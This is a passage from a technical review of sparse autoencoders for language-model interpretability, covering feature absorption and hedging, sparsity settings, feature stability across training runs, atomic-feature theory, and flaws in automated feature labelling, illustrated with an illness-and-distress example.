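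When the second concept could also appear alone, but less often, the result depended on the L1 penalty. The feature mixed the two concepts at a coefficient of 0.001 but not at 0.1. A mixed feature fires weakly on inputs that contain only the second concept, and a strong enough penalty raises the loss from that firing enough to prevent mixing. Illness and distress are probably closer to this case than to a strict hierarchy, so whether an SAE joins them may depend on details of its training.

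A negative correlation between two concepts also caused mixing. The feature for one concept then included a negative amount of the other, and a stronger penalty did not prevent this. For example, an illness feature could contain a negative amount of amusement. Steering with it would make the text less funny, even though the passages that activate it have nothing to do with humor.

An SAE with two features recovered both concepts in these correlated cases, so the mixing came from having too few features. Chanin and colleagues distinguish hedging from absorption mainly by comparing the encoder with the decoder. Hedging mixes the second concept into the encoder and decoder in the same way. In absorption, the encoder of the general concept's feature subtracts the specific concept, but the decoder doesn't contain it.

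| | Absorption | Hedging |
|---|---|---|
| Part of the loss that rewards it | Sparsity | Reconstruction error |
| Features available | Enough for both concepts | Too few |
| How the concepts appear | One appears only, or almost only, with the other | Any correlation, positive or negative |
| Encoder and decoder | Different | Mixed alike |
| Effect of a wider dictionary | More absorption | Less hedging |

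A difference between encoder and decoder does not prove absorption, however, because an encoder also has to tilt away from directions that overlap in the model itself, such as illness and distress in the earlier example, which had a cosine of 0.8. The 2024 paper also acknowledges that the difference may have other causes.

Nobody knows the true concepts in a real model, so Chanin and colleagues measured hedging indirectly. They trained SAEs on Gemma 2 2B, added 64 new features to each, and continued training both the original and the extended version on the same text. If an old feature had included components of concepts that now had their own features, its decoder direction should lose those components. They measured how much the old features' decoders changed along the new features' directions, beyond the change expected along 64 random directions. Using the decoder separates hedging from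 absorption, because absorption by a new feature changes the old feature's encoder but not its decoder.

Hedging was far more severe in dictionaries of 4,096 features or fewer. It declined as the dictionaries grew but did not reach zero even at 65,536 features, the widest tested. In one case, the researchers added a single feature, which learned to respond to stylesheets in web pages. Among the old features, the one for the "rel" attribute, which web pages use mainly to link stylesheets, lost the largest component along the new feature's direction. So at least some of the lost components belong to concepts that plausibly appear together. The researchers expect hedging in nearly every SAE trained on a language model, because even very wide dictionaries seem to miss concepts.

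### Reducing one problem and worsening the other

In 2025, Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues proposed Matryoshka SAEs to prevent absorption. These SAEs order their features and require the first few to reconstruct the activation on their own. For example, a dictionary of 32,768 features might also have to reconstruct the activation well from its first 128 features, its first 512 and so on. The loss adds up the errors at all these levels. A general feature near the front then has to activate on all of its tokens, because the specific feature that could replace it on some of them comes later and is missing from the early reconstructions.

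The inner levels of a Matryoshka SAE are in effect very narrow SAEs, so they hedge. In the illness example, an inner level with one feature would learn the direction with cosines of 0.85 and 0.53. Matryoshka training would keep the illness feature firing on distressed passages but mix distress into its decoder direction. For steering, that is worse than the feature failing to fire on those passages.

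Absorption subtracts the specific concept from the general feature's encoder and hedging adds it, so Chanin and colleagues tried to make the two cancel by multiplying the inner level's loss by a coefficient $\beta$. On artificial data with one general concept and three equally common specific ones, $\beta = 0.25$ gave nearly perfect features. When the specific concepts differed in frequency, no single value worked for all of them. The best value they found, 0.17, left some hedging of the most common concept and some absorption of the rarest.

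They also tried this balancing on Gemma 2 2B, with five levels and ten training runs for each setting. Giving each inner level 0.75 times the weight of the next larger one beat both ordinary and standard Matryoshka SAEs on several tests, including one of how well a few features detect a concept. But scores kept improving at higher weights on a test of whether removing a few features can separate two properties that always go together in a dataset, such as profession and gender. This test most resembles separating content from affect, so it remains unclear how much balancing would help there. The researchers could not explain why its results differed from those of a related test.

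Widening the dictionary should reduce hedging, but in the Gemma Scope autoencoders it increased absorption. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (Peng, Kleinberg and Garg, 2026) predicts that general features lost at intermediate widths return in larger dictionaries if the sparsity is well chosen. Peng and colleagues tested SAEs with 512 to 131,072 features on three hierarchies (prefixes, geography and species). At every level of the hierarchies, SAEs with 65,000 or 131,000 features gave the best recovery. In some cases, recovery of general features fell and then rose as the dictionary grew. This would reconcile their results with the increase in absorption, since the absorption study compared only dictionaries of 16,000 and 65,000 features. But they studied two embedding models, which turn a whole text into one vector, and the pattern may not hold in the residual stream of a model that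 generates text.

### When L0 is too low

An SAE can also have enough features overall but be limited to using too few of them at once. In the illness example, the correct dictionary needs 1.5 active features on average. If only one feature can fire per token, the correct dictionary has an average squared error of 0.5, while the dictionary with the mixed feature has no error.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Sparse but Wrong*, showed how sensitive SAEs are to this limit. They used artificial data with five perpendicular concepts, two of them active on average, and made one concept positively correlated with each of the other four. At an L0 of 2, the SAE recovered all five. At 1.8, the features for the other four each gained a component of the concept they were correlated with. This SAE had started at the correct solution, so training moved it away. When the correlations were negative,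 the added component was negative, and when there was no correlation, the features did not mix concepts.

In a larger test with 50 concepts, of which 11 were active on average, an SAE with an L0 of 5 reached a squared error of 2.73. The correct dictionary, limited to the same L0, had an error of 4.88. The standard way to compare SAE designs is to plot reconstruction error against L0 and prefer the lower curve, but this would rank the correct dictionary below a mixed one whenever L0 is too low. The researchers also prove, for a simple case, that the correct dictionary is not a local minimum of the error below the true L0, so a better starting point or a different optimizer would not help.

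Setting L0 too high also caused mixing, but many features stayed correct, whereas setting it too low affected all of them. The mixing from a low L0 was also harder to undo. SAEs that began training at an L0 of 20 and moved down to 11 learned the right features, but SAEs that began at 2 and moved up to 11 kept many wrong ones.

For real models, where the true L0 is unknown, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso suggest measuring the average absolute cosine similarity between pairs of decoder directions. This average rises when many features contain pieces of the same concepts. On the artificial data, it was lowest at the true L0. They also trained SAEs with 32,768 features on Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B, and found that the average rose sharply once L0 fell below roughly 200. The SAEs also did best near an L0 of 200 on a separate test of how well a few features can detect a known concept. Many public SAEs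 have an L0 below 100, which is too low by this standard.

The figure of 200 is less certain than the general point. For one layer of Gemma 2 2B, the average cosine was nearly flat over a wide range of L0 values, and the researchers recommend this measure mainly for ruling out values that are clearly wrong. The absorption study found the cleanest first-letter features in the same model at much lower values, around 25 to 50 in earlier layers and 50 to 100 in later ones, though Chanin and colleagues warn against treating these as optimal because results differ between letters. The right L0 also depends on the SAE's width. When an SAE had only 25 features for the 50 artificial concepts, the best L0 fell from 11 to about 7.6, and some hedging remained even at that value.

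A single L0 may not suit every feature. At an L0 of 750 on Gemma 2 2B, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso saw signs that some features became cleaner and others more mixed. JumpReLU autoencoders, which have a separate threshold for each feature, handled high L0 better than BatchTopK autoencoders did.

A higher L0 should also weaken the incentive for absorption in TopK-style autoencoders. If two features can fire on every illness token, the correct dictionary and the absorbed one both reconstruct the activations perfectly and have the same loss. In practice, using a second feature on a token leaves one fewer for other concepts, so some incentive remains. An L1 penalty favors absorption at any L0 because it increases with total activation.

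### What clean features cost

Mencattini, Montagna and Locatello (2026), in *The Rate-Distortion-Polysemanticity Tradeoff in SAEs*, put these effects into one framework. They treat an SAE as a code for transmitting activations. The rate $R$ is L0, and the distortion $D$ is the average squared error. They add a third quantity, polysemanticity, which for $m$ features is

$$P = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\Big(1 - \max_{\ell}\,\cos^2(d_i, v_\ell)\Big),$$

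where $d_i$ is a feature's direction and the $v_\ell$ are the true concept directions. It is zero when every feature lines up with one concept. In the illness example, $P$ is 0.25 for the absorbed pair and 0.28 for the single hedged feature, which rises to 0.47 when distress accompanies 90 percent of illness tokens.

Their first theorem is that a stricter limit on $P$ never reduces the rate needed for a given distortion, or the distortion at a given rate. This holds for any data because a stricter limit only removes candidates. The theorem alone does not show that clean features increase the rate or the distortion, and for some data they increase neither.

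To calculate the cost, they assume perpendicular concepts that are either on or off, an SAE without offsets, and features made by adding whole concepts together. Every clean dictionary then satisfies

$$R + D = \text{the average number of concepts present}.$$

The illness tokens contain 1.5 concepts on average. Separate features for illness and distress have $R = 1.5$ and $D = 0$, while a single illness feature has $R = 1$ and $D = 0.5$. The absorbed pair, which is not clean, has $R = 1$ and $D = 0$. A clean SAE therefore needs half a feature more per token to reach $D = 0$. This difference grows as concepts appear together more often.

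Mencattini and colleagues found the same pattern when they trained SAEs on artificial data with 20 concepts in 6 dimensions and penalized mixed features to varying degrees. Dictionaries with fewer mixed features needed more active features or reconstructed the data less accurately. They conclude that polysemanticity is a problem of the data and that changes to an SAE's design have to take this into account. If they are right, training a standard SAE more thoroughly would not remove bundled features and could produce more of them.

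They do not claim that their assumptions hold for real activations, and computing $P$ requires knowing the true concepts. So for SAEs on Gemma and GPT-2, they could only check whether existing measures of interpretability behave as a measure of polysemanticity should. None of the widely used measures clearly passed, and the one based on a language model's explanations did worse than much simpler ones. So there is no reliable way yet to measure how bundled a real dictionary's features are overall.

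SAEs can fail to recover concepts even when the concepts appear independently. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* analyses this case for SAEs with no sparsity penalty, so all the errors it finds come from superposition. In one example, three concepts have strengths of 0.5, 1.0 and 0.8, and the model stores the last two in opposite directions, so they partly cancel. The SAE's features activate at 0.5, 0.2 and 0, which means the strongest feature belongs to the weakest concept. The paper proves that recovery becomes exact when concepts are extremely sparse, because almost every token then contains at most one concept.

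Illness and distress break this condition even when they are rare. If illness appears on only one token in 10,000, half of those tokens still contain distress. The paper's remedy gives less weight in the loss to activation dimensions where many concepts interfere, and the paper reports that this produces cleaner features. But its theory assumes that concepts are independent, so the improvement may not extend to concepts that appear together.

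Peng and colleagues point out that no dictionary can separate two concepts that always appear together in the training data. If the concepts usually appear together, an SAE can learn the difference only from the exceptions, such as calm passages about illness. For some pairs of subject and tone, the training text may contain very few exceptions.

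## Whether there are clean units to find

A feature can be bundled only if there are simpler units for it to combine. The toy models above start with a fixed list of concepts. Nobody has such a list for a real language model, and researchers disagree about whether one exists. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) call a set of units canonical if it is unique (no other set would do as well), complete (it leaves nothing out) and atomic (none of its members breaks down further). They doubt that SAEs find such a set.

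### Features that split and combine

As a dictionary grows, one broad feature often splits into several narrower ones, as the base64 feature did in 2023. If splitting were the only change, a small dictionary would contain coarser versions of the features in a large one.

Leask and colleagues tested this by moving features between SAEs of different sizes, mostly SAEs for a single layer of GPT-2 Small. They added features from a dictionary of 1,536 features to one of 768. Features whose decoder directions had a cosine similarity below 0.7 with every feature in the smaller dictionary tended to lower the reconstruction error, so they carried information that dictionary lacked. One of these fired on the phrase "make sure", and its nearest counterparts had cosine similarities of only about 0.3. Features with closer counterparts tended to raise the error, because the combined dictionary added the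 same content twice.

Some features in the larger dictionary resembled several features in the smaller one, which suggests that the larger dictionary combined features instead of splitting them. Leask and colleagues illustrate this with three shapes in three colors. Six features, one for each color and each shape, can describe any colored shape with two active at a time. With nine features, one for each pair such as "blue square", only one has to be active. As with illness and distress, the joint feature lowers the L1 penalty. But here the two concepts don't have to be correlated, so a large dictionary can join unrelated concepts.

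To see whether features can be split into smaller ones, the researchers trained a second SAE, called a meta-SAE, on the decoder directions of the first. The first SAE had 49,152 features. The meta-SAE had 2,304 and used about four of them for each direction. It split the Albert Einstein feature into units for science, famous people, astronomy, Germany, electricity and words starting with a capital E. It split the feature for the Android operating system into units for mobile phones, operating systems and Californian cities. In a test on 1,000 features, GPT-4o-mini read the descriptions of a feature's parts and had to pick that feature from five options. It was right 73 percent of the time, compared with 20 percent by chance.

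These parts may not be the simplest units either. The meta-SAE explained only 55 percent of the variance in the decoder directions, and it also has a sparsity limit, so it too can merge simpler units. Its units resemble the features of an ordinary SAE of similar size, but the experiment does not show that GPT-2 computes with them. If the decomposition is roughly right, though, steering with the Android feature would also push the model slightly towards Californian cities, which are not part of its label.

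### Different runs, different features

An SAE that recovered a fixed set of units should find them again when training starts from different random weights. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) matched the features of two such runs. They counted a feature as shared if matching by encoder and matching by decoder gave it the same partner, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in both cases. For SAEs with 131,000 features trained on an MLP in Llama 3 8B, 30 percent of features were shared. For smaller SAEs on Pythia 160M, 42 percent were shared, and when nine runs were compared, about 35 percent of features still appeared in only one.

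Some of the unshared features were interpretable. One fired on abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases, and a language model's description of it predicted its activity well. A single run therefore misses some interpretable features. Agreement across runs also depended on the sparsity method, and was much higher for SAEs with an L1 penalty than for TopK SAEs.

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, looked more closely at the features that fail to reappear. They trained 96 TopK SAEs on one layer of GPT-2, each with 16,384 features, and compared decoder directions. About 52 percent of the features had a match in at least 95 percent of the other runs, and about 10 percent had a match in at most 5 percent. The overlap looks higher than in the Llama study partly because the dictionaries are smaller and the encoders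 don't have to match. The stable features carried most of the information needed for reconstruction and next-token prediction. The unstable features were rarer and more often responded to surface details. Their explanations mentioned substrings 39 percent of the time, compared with 11 percent for stable features.

However, the unstable features from one run, taken together, spanned nearly the same subspace as those from another. Gerasimov and colleagues reproduced this with 100 artificial concepts in a 32-dimensional space, where 20 of the concepts lay in a single plane. The SAEs recovered the other 80 almost perfectly every time, but a feature from the plane had only about a 25 percent chance of reappearing in another run. Each run found the plane but divided it differently. The researchers do not claim that every unstable feature in a real model arises this way.

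If "illness" and "distress" lie in such a plane, one run might learn a nearly pure illness feature and another an equal mixture of the two. The amount of distress in a feature would then depend on the run's starting weights, and retraining from different ones would reveal this. But a feature that appears in every run can still be bundled, because absorption and hedging lower the training loss and so should push every run towards the same mixture.

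A convincing label is even weaker evidence of a real unit. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights, the share of stable features fell sharply, but automatic explanations of the features could still score well.

Accurate reconstruction doesn't settle whether there are clean units to find either. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, compared SAEs trained on small amounts of data with a reference trained on 500 million activations. On Gemma 2 2B, an SAE trained on 5 million activations came fairly close to the reference in reconstruction but shared only 2 percent of its features. An SAE trained on 50 million shared 29 percent. For this reason, the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) recommends reporting stability across runs alongside reconstruction loss.

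### Concepts with more than one dimension

Runs may disagree partly because some concepts have no single direction to find. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels, Michaud and colleagues, 2024) defines a multi-dimensional feature as irreducible if no rotation or shift of its axes splits it into two parts that are either statistically independent or never active together. A feature for latitude and longitude could be reducible because the two may vary independently, and a feature for dog breeds could be reducible because a text that mentions one breed usually doesn't mention another.

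The days of the week do much better on this test. Engels and colleagues grouped SAE features with similar decoder directions, rebuilt activations from one group at a time, and found the days arranged in order around a circle in GPT-2 and Mistral 7B. By intervening on such circles, they also confirmed that Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B use them to do arithmetic with days and months.

Their test does not necessarily favor the units a person would choose, however. Suppose the strengths of illness and distress follow a joint normal distribution, with equal variances and a positive correlation. The test splits the plane into two independent parts, but the parts are

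$$\frac{c+a}{\sqrt2} \quad\text{and}\quad \frac{c-a}{\sqrt2},$$

where $c$ is the direction for illness and $a$ the one for distress. These are the same kind of units as "cat plus car" and "cat minus car". If independence decides what counts as a unit, the mixture is the unit and pure illness is the combination.

Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, extend the argument to curved shapes, or manifolds, such as those they found for temperature, color and age in Llama 3.1 8B. An SAE can represent a manifold with a few features that together span the space it lies in, or with many features that each cover one patch. They trained five types of SAE and found a mixture of the two, with more features than the shape needed and a lot of overlap. Among the features for calendar years, some fired on years ending in a particular digit, and others carried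 information about the decade.

A circle also shows why steering with one feature can fail. If the seven days lie at equal angles on a circle of radius 1, adding Thursday's vector to an activation at Wednesday gives a vector that points halfway between the two days and has length 1.8, well outside the circle. To reach Thursday, a researcher has to add Thursday's vector and subtract Wednesday's. When Bhalla and colleagues moved activations between the average positions of two such values, the model's output changed smoothly. They suggest that leaving the manifold explains why steering with single features is often unreliable, but they do not test this directly.

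Affect may also need to be treated as multidimensional, because valence and arousal are already two dimensions. A feature labeled "distress" could cover one patch of a larger surface of emotions, and what looks like a mixture of distress and anger could be a point between the two on that surface.

### A separate code for combinations

In all of these accounts, an activation is still a sum of parts. Claflin (2026), in *Feature Integration Spaces*, proposes that models also store how concepts combine, in a second code that shares the same neurons. For example, "surprise" produces joy when combined with "birthday" but anxiety when combined with "diagnosis". If this is right, an unexpected emotion under steering could come from how the steered concept combines with a concept in the prompt, and neither concept's direction would contain that emotion.

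To test the idea, Claflin added a component to an SAE for OpenLLaMA-3B that corrects its reconstruction using both single features and products of pairs of features. Training the SAE and the component together reduced the reconstruction error by 41 percent. But in an earlier version that trained them separately, about 95 percent of the correction came from the linear part, which contains no interactions between features. Much of the gain may therefore come from the extra capacity.

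The more direct test crossed formal and informal text with emotional and neutral text. Claflin chose one of the added component's 7,500 features because its activity differed strongly across the four conditions. Changing that feature affected word probabilities in a way that depended jointly on formality and emotion ($p = 0.027$). This is weak support for a second code because it rests on one selected feature and short word lists.

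### The atomic theory

Peng and colleagues take the opposite position and argue that fixed units exist. Their one postulate is a strict version of the linear representation hypothesis, in which every text's representation $f(x)$ is exactly

$$f(x) = A\,z(x),$$

where the columns of $A$ are $M$ fixed directions, which they call atoms, and $z(x)$ lists how strongly each atom is present. At most $K$ atoms are active on any text, none has a negative strength, and the directions are distinct enough that $f(x)$ determines the strengths.

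They then prove that the atoms are unique if texts are varied enough, meaning that every set of $K$ atoms occurs together in some texts, in many different proportions. Then no other dictionary can describe every text exactly with fewer than $K$ active units. A dictionary of the same size and sparsity must consist of the same atoms, and a smaller one needs at least $2K$ active units on some text.

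This does not contradict the earlier illness example, in which the absorbed pair described every token exactly with one active feature while the clean pair sometimes needed two. In that example, distress never appeared without illness and both were simply on or off, so the variety that the theorem requires was missing. The theorem also does not apply to the "blue square" dictionary, because nothing there is both blue and red and the strengths never vary. The dispute is therefore partly about how varied real text is.

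Their second result, the recovery principle, covers SAEs that are too small and trained on limited data. As an SAE grows, it should recover more atoms, starting with the most common in its training data. It should recover an atom once that atom is common enough compared with all the atoms beyond the dictionary's size combined.

Peng and colleagues explain the intuition with a person who sees a tree beside a sidewalk every day. With a very small vocabulary, the person might invent the word "sidewalktree", which saves one word in the dictionary and one in each description. But to describe a tree on its own, they would also need "nosidewalk". The dictionary would then have two words, the same number as with "tree" and "sidewalk", and describing a tree on its own would take two words instead of one. The simpler words are therefore better when trees also appear without sidewalks.

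If the frequency of atoms falls with the square of their rank, the number of atoms the guarantee covers grows only with the square root of the dictionary's size. For a dictionary of 131,072 atoms, that is around 360, up to an unknown constant. The SAEs recovered far more than that in the researchers' simulations.

### Testing for atoms

Peng and colleagues trained SAEs of nine sizes on two embedding models, llama-embed-nemotron-8b and Google's gemini-embedding-2. If the principle holds, common features should still appear in larger dictionaries. In the SAEs with 4,096 features, 73 percent of features for the Google model and 69 percent for the other had a match in every larger size, up to 131,072 features.

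Common features should also appear when the training data changes. Between pairs of SAEs trained on different collections of text, 26 to 59 percent of features matched. For principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the main axes of variation in the data, the figure was at most 15 percent and usually close to zero. The directions SAEs learn therefore depend much less on the data than those PCA learns.

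In one case from the Google model, the general feature for words starting with "a" was lost to splitting and returned in a larger dictionary, as the theory predicts. The table gives the share of examples on which the feature fired.

| Features in the SAE | "ah" words | "ab" words | "ap" words | "as" words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 100% | 96% | 88% | 99% |
| 2,048 | 100% | 24% | 34% | 39% |
| 131,072 | 100% | 95% | 93% | 98% |

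At the middle size, separate features for "ab", "ap" and "as" had taken over most of those words, and each also included part of the general "a" direction. Peng and colleagues call such mixtures molecules. They describe the largest SAE's features as pure, but only because they use those features as stand-ins for the atoms, so this part of the analysis can't show that the largest SAE is free of mixtures. The dip disappeared when they allowed the smaller SAEs as many active features as the largest ones. Overly strict sparsity therefore seems to cause more of the splitting than dictionary size does.

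Peng and colleagues apply the same idea to Claude 3 Sonnet. Templeton and colleagues had found features for Alcatraz and the Presidio, two other San Francisco landmarks, near the Golden Gate Bridge feature. Peng and colleagues suggest that an overly strong sparsity penalty caused all of these directions to contain a shared San Francisco atom. If so, the Golden Gate Bridge steering experiment also added some of that atom.

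They also reply to the work on manifolds. Small sets of their features trace curved shapes for dates and colors, and they argue that correlations between the strengths of ordinary atoms are enough to produce such shapes. A curve in the activations is therefore compatible with both views.

### How far the evidence for atoms reaches

The tests show that many features are reproducible but not that they are clean. Two directions count as a match at a cosine of 0.7, the threshold also used by Paulo and Belrose and by Gerasimov and colleagues. An even mixture of two perpendicular concepts has a cosine of 0.707 with each, so a feature that is half illness and half distress would match a pure illness feature. The figures of 73 and 69 percent can therefore include bundles, though Peng and colleagues also repeat the comparison at other thresholds. Training on different texts wouldn't necessarily reveal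 the bundles, because illness and distress tend to appear together in most collections of writing.

The tests also cover only embedding models. Peng and colleagues suggest the residual stream, where steering usually acts, as a natural next step. None of their hierarchies involved emotional tone, so the results don't show whether a wider dictionary would separate a subject from its usual tone.

The recovery principle assumes that whenever one atom is active, there is a fixed minimum chance that any other given atom is absent. This rules out two atoms that always occur together, which can't be separated. The guarantee should weaken well before that point, as texts with only one of the two become rarer. Content that nearly always comes with one particular affect is in this range.

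Newer SAE designs face the same limit. In *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026) define an SAE as identifiable if independent runs produce nearly the same dictionary and nearly the same activations. They prove that having nearly the same dictionary does not guarantee nearly the same activations. For example, if a dictionary has features for illness, distress and the two together, an SAE can represent a distressed passage about illness exactly, using either the first two features or the third alone. Two runs could therefore learn the same directions but differ in whether the illness feature fires on that passage.

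Nelson and colleagues modify a TopK SAE by using a more capable encoder, requiring features that fire together to be sufficiently distinct, and allowing negative activations so that one feature can cover a direction and its opposite. They report that these changes improve stability and reconstruction. But their proof, too, assumes that no two features always occur together.

These limits concern the text used to train the SAE. The language model usually learned from far more text, and may have learned to separate a subject from a tone, such as distress, that always accompanies it in the SAE's training text. A researcher can check by writing calm passages about the subject and comparing the model's activations on them with its activations on distressed passages.

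## How features get their labels and what the labels leave out

A dictionary can have millions of features, so a language model writes the labels from whatever passages the pipeline collects. Automated labelling rarely compares calm and distressed passages about the same subject, so a label can cover only half of a bundled feature and still get a perfect score.

### From activating passages to a scored label

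Most labelling pipelines are based on one that Bills and colleagues at OpenAI built for neurons in 2023. As Zhang and Wang describe it, the pipeline runs a model over a large body of text and keeps the five 64-token passages on which the neuron fires most strongly. It converts the activations to whole numbers from 0 to 10. GPT-4 reads the passages with these numbers and writes a short description of what activates the neuron. GPT-4 then uses only the description to predict the number for each token in some new passages. The description's score is the correlation between the predicted and actual activations. Of the 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL, only about 1,000 had descriptions that scored 0.8 or higher.

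Predicting a number for every token is expensive. In 2024 the research group EleutherAI released a cheaper pipeline, Delphi, in which the scoring model only predicts whether a feature fires in a passage. This cut the cost of labelling 1.5 million features from about $200,000 to about $1,300. SAEBench, a public benchmark for SAEs, scores labels in a similar way.

Every step can lose information. The passages that activate a feature most strongly may not be representative. The 2023 feature for Arabic script, for example, fired mostly on other text when it was barely active, and a describer given only the top passages would miss that text. EleutherAI found that descriptions based on top passages alone were too narrow, and Delphi now samples evenly from weak to strong activations. Many other pipelines still rely mainly on the top passages.

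The describer also has to summarize what it reads in a phrase. If every passage is an anguished account of an illness, the label may be just "illness", because the subject is easier to name than the tone and seems like a complete answer. None of the studies discussed here measures how often describers name the subject and leave out the tone.

The label also depends on the comparison passages. Pipelines usually draw these at random from the whole body of text, so nearly all of them are about other subjects. If calm medical writing makes up 1 in 200 passages, a random set of 20 has about a 10 percent chance of containing any.

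### Two labels with the same score

In this invented example, a feature fires only on distressed accounts of illness. The scoring set contains 20 such passages and 20 calm ones about football, cooking and tax. The table shows the share of passages for which each label correctly predicts whether the feature fires, first on this set and then with more comparison passages.

| Label | Original 40 passages | With 20 calm medical passages | With 20 distressed passages on other subjects as well |
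|---|---|---|---|
| "illness" | 100% | 67% | 75% |
| "distress" | 100% | 100% | 75% |
| "distress about illness" | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The labels "illness", "distress" and "distress about illness" all get a perfect score on the original set, so the score can't show which one is accurate. Testing the feature on calm medical text can distinguish "illness" from "distress about illness", but ruling out "distress" requires distressed text about something else, such as debt.

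Zhang and Wang report a similar criticism from Gao and colleagues at OpenAI. The label "stop" can score well for a feature that actually fires on "don't stop" or "can't stop", because the scoring method rewards broad labels that cover every passage that activates the feature.

Better comparison passages are not always enough. The hedged feature from the earlier two-concept model fires at 1.38 on distressed passages about illness and at 0.85 on calm ones. A yes-or-no test would count both as firing, so the calm passages would support the label "illness". Predicting the strength of the activation helps little. Suppose the scoring set has 10 distressed medical passages, 10 calm ones and 20 on other subjects. A scorer that predicts 1 for all medical passages and 0 for the rest gets a correlation of 0.95 with the true activations. A scorer that reads "distress about illness" literally, and predicts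 1 only for the distressed medical passages, gets 0.81. The label that omits the tone scores higher, even though the feature's decoder direction contains a good deal of distress.

All these scores measure when a feature fires, which depends on its encoder. If distress is present only in the feature's decoder direction, no choice of comparison passages can reveal it.

A high score also doesn't show how many concepts a feature covers. Zhang and Wang point out that a description listing five unrelated triggers can score as well as one that names a single concept, provided the list is accurate. Some pipelines limit the length of descriptions to discourage such lists, but a short description can still combine concepts, as "distress about illness" does.

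### Labels that miss the trigger

Some public labels are wrong even about when a feature fires. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt, 2026) examined features from the Llama Scope collection for Llama 3.1 8B, with labels written by OpenAI's o4-mini. A layer 18 feature labelled "mentions of coffee and related terms" responded as expected to coffee in English, German and Japanese, but a layer 29 feature labelled "references to coffee" fired on the letters "coff", including those in "coffin".

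Ronge and colleagues then suppressed the layer 29 feature while the model completed a sentence about people lowering something at a funeral. The model switched from "coffin" to words such as "casket". The feature's effect on the output matched the texts that activated it, but its label described neither correctly.

Another feature, labelled "references to exposure to hazards or influential experiences", also fired on exposure in photography. Ronge and colleagues suggest that the feature may combine several concepts or that the describer may have mislabelled it, but they don't settle which. They chose their examples by hand, so the paper doesn't estimate how common such errors are. A few comparison passages about cameras or funerals would have revealed the problems with these two labels.

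### Weighting features by their share of activation

Zhang and Wang's alternative scoring method tests whether a label can predict differences in strength. The method is part of a larger proposal about what a whole dictionary should look like. They aim for a set of "atomic interpretable units", basic units in which people can explain what a model does, and derive five criteria from this aim.

| Criterion | Requirement |
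|---|---|
| Monosemanticity | Each feature represents one concept |
| Non-redundancy | Each concept has one feature |
| Completeness | The features cover all the concepts |
| No dead units | Every feature has a use |
| Per-input sparsity | Few features fire on any one input |

The first four criteria describe a one-to-one match between features and concepts. The fifth is included because an explanation with a thousand terms would be useless to a person, even if each term matched a single concept.

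Monosemanticity and redundancy are properties of single features and pairs of features, so a score for a whole dictionary requires some way of combining them. Most benchmarks take a plain average. Zhang and Wang object that a few features account for much of the activation. In the dictionaries they examined, the ten features that fired most often typically made up 7.8 percent of the total activation on an input, out of thousands of features. They therefore measure each feature's dominance, its average share of the total:

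$$\rho_i(x) = \frac{|f_i(x)|}{\sum_j |f_j(x)|}, \qquad \bar\rho_i = \text{the average of } \rho_i(x) \text{ over all tokens}.$$

Their method, Dominance-Aware Monosemanticity Evaluation (DAME), sorts features by $\bar\rho_i$ into four equal groups and samples the same number from each. Each group gets its own score, and an overall score can weight each feature by its dominance.

For every sampled feature, a language model reads the 20 passages that activate the feature most strongly and writes a description of at most 15 words. A judge model then receives the description and three other passages, which activate the feature strongly, moderately and weakly, and ranks the passages by activation strength. The score is the share of rankings that are entirely correct, which would be one in six by random guessing.

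This test could reveal that the label "illness" is incomplete for the hedged illness feature. The feature's strong passages would be distressed and many of its weak ones calm, and a judge given only that label could not tell them apart. The test would be less likely to reveal the same problem for the invented feature that fires only on distressed accounts of illness, because the weak passages come mainly from texts on which a feature fires, so few of them would be calm.

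For each of 80 artificial features, Zhang and Wang paired the correct description with one that was right about when the feature fired but swapped its strong and moderate activations. DAME rated the correct description higher for all 80 features. Scoring by predicted strength, in the style of the 2023 pipeline, did so for 67, and yes-or-no scoring did so for at most 22.

The main study covered more than 600 SAEs and over 28,000 features. For the most dominant quarter of features, the judge ordered the passages perfectly 61.8 percent of the time, compared with 64.1 percent for the other three quarters. The difference is statistically significant but small (Cohen's $d$ = −0.28), and it appeared in 65 percent of the SAEs. It was larger for TopK and BatchTopK autoencoders, at 5.1 and 5.9 percentage points. Gated and JumpReLU autoencoders showed no significant difference, possibly because Zhang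 and Wang trained them at settings that left very many features active.

The judge may simply find some features harder to rank, so Zhang and Wang also trained 105 SAEs on artificial data with known concepts. In 71 of them, dominant features were significantly less specific to a single concept. This supports the main result without relying on a judge.

Dominant features were also more redundant. Zhang and Wang counted two features as redundant if their decoder directions had a cosine of at least 0.7. Features in the top quarter typically had 1.64 times as many redundant partners as the average active feature, and many of these partners had quite different encoders. They call this feature sharding and illustrate it with a dictionary that has several color features instead of one, each writing the color direction in a different context.

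In an SAE for the model Pythia 160M, one feature fired on "the" and another on possessives such as "whose". The first fired 316 times in the sample and the second 57 times, but they fired together only 7 times. Their decoder directions had a cosine similarity of 0.74. Adding the first direction raised the model's raw score (its logit) for the word "aim" by 0.56, and adding the second raised it by 0.61. Labels based on activating texts would make these features look different, although their effects are similar.

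Emotional tone could be split across features in the same way. One feature might add a distressed tone when the subject is illness and another when it is bereavement, and they would probably be labeled "illness" and "bereavement" without mentioning distress. Zhang and Wang did not look for this.

Dominance is a feature's share of the autoencoder's activation, which may not match its influence on the output. Zhang and Wang acknowledge that this influence depends on what later layers do with the feature. They studied mostly small models, but found the same drop in label quality among dominant features in SAEs for some larger ones, up to Qwen3 32B.

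### Ambiguous words and sorted texts

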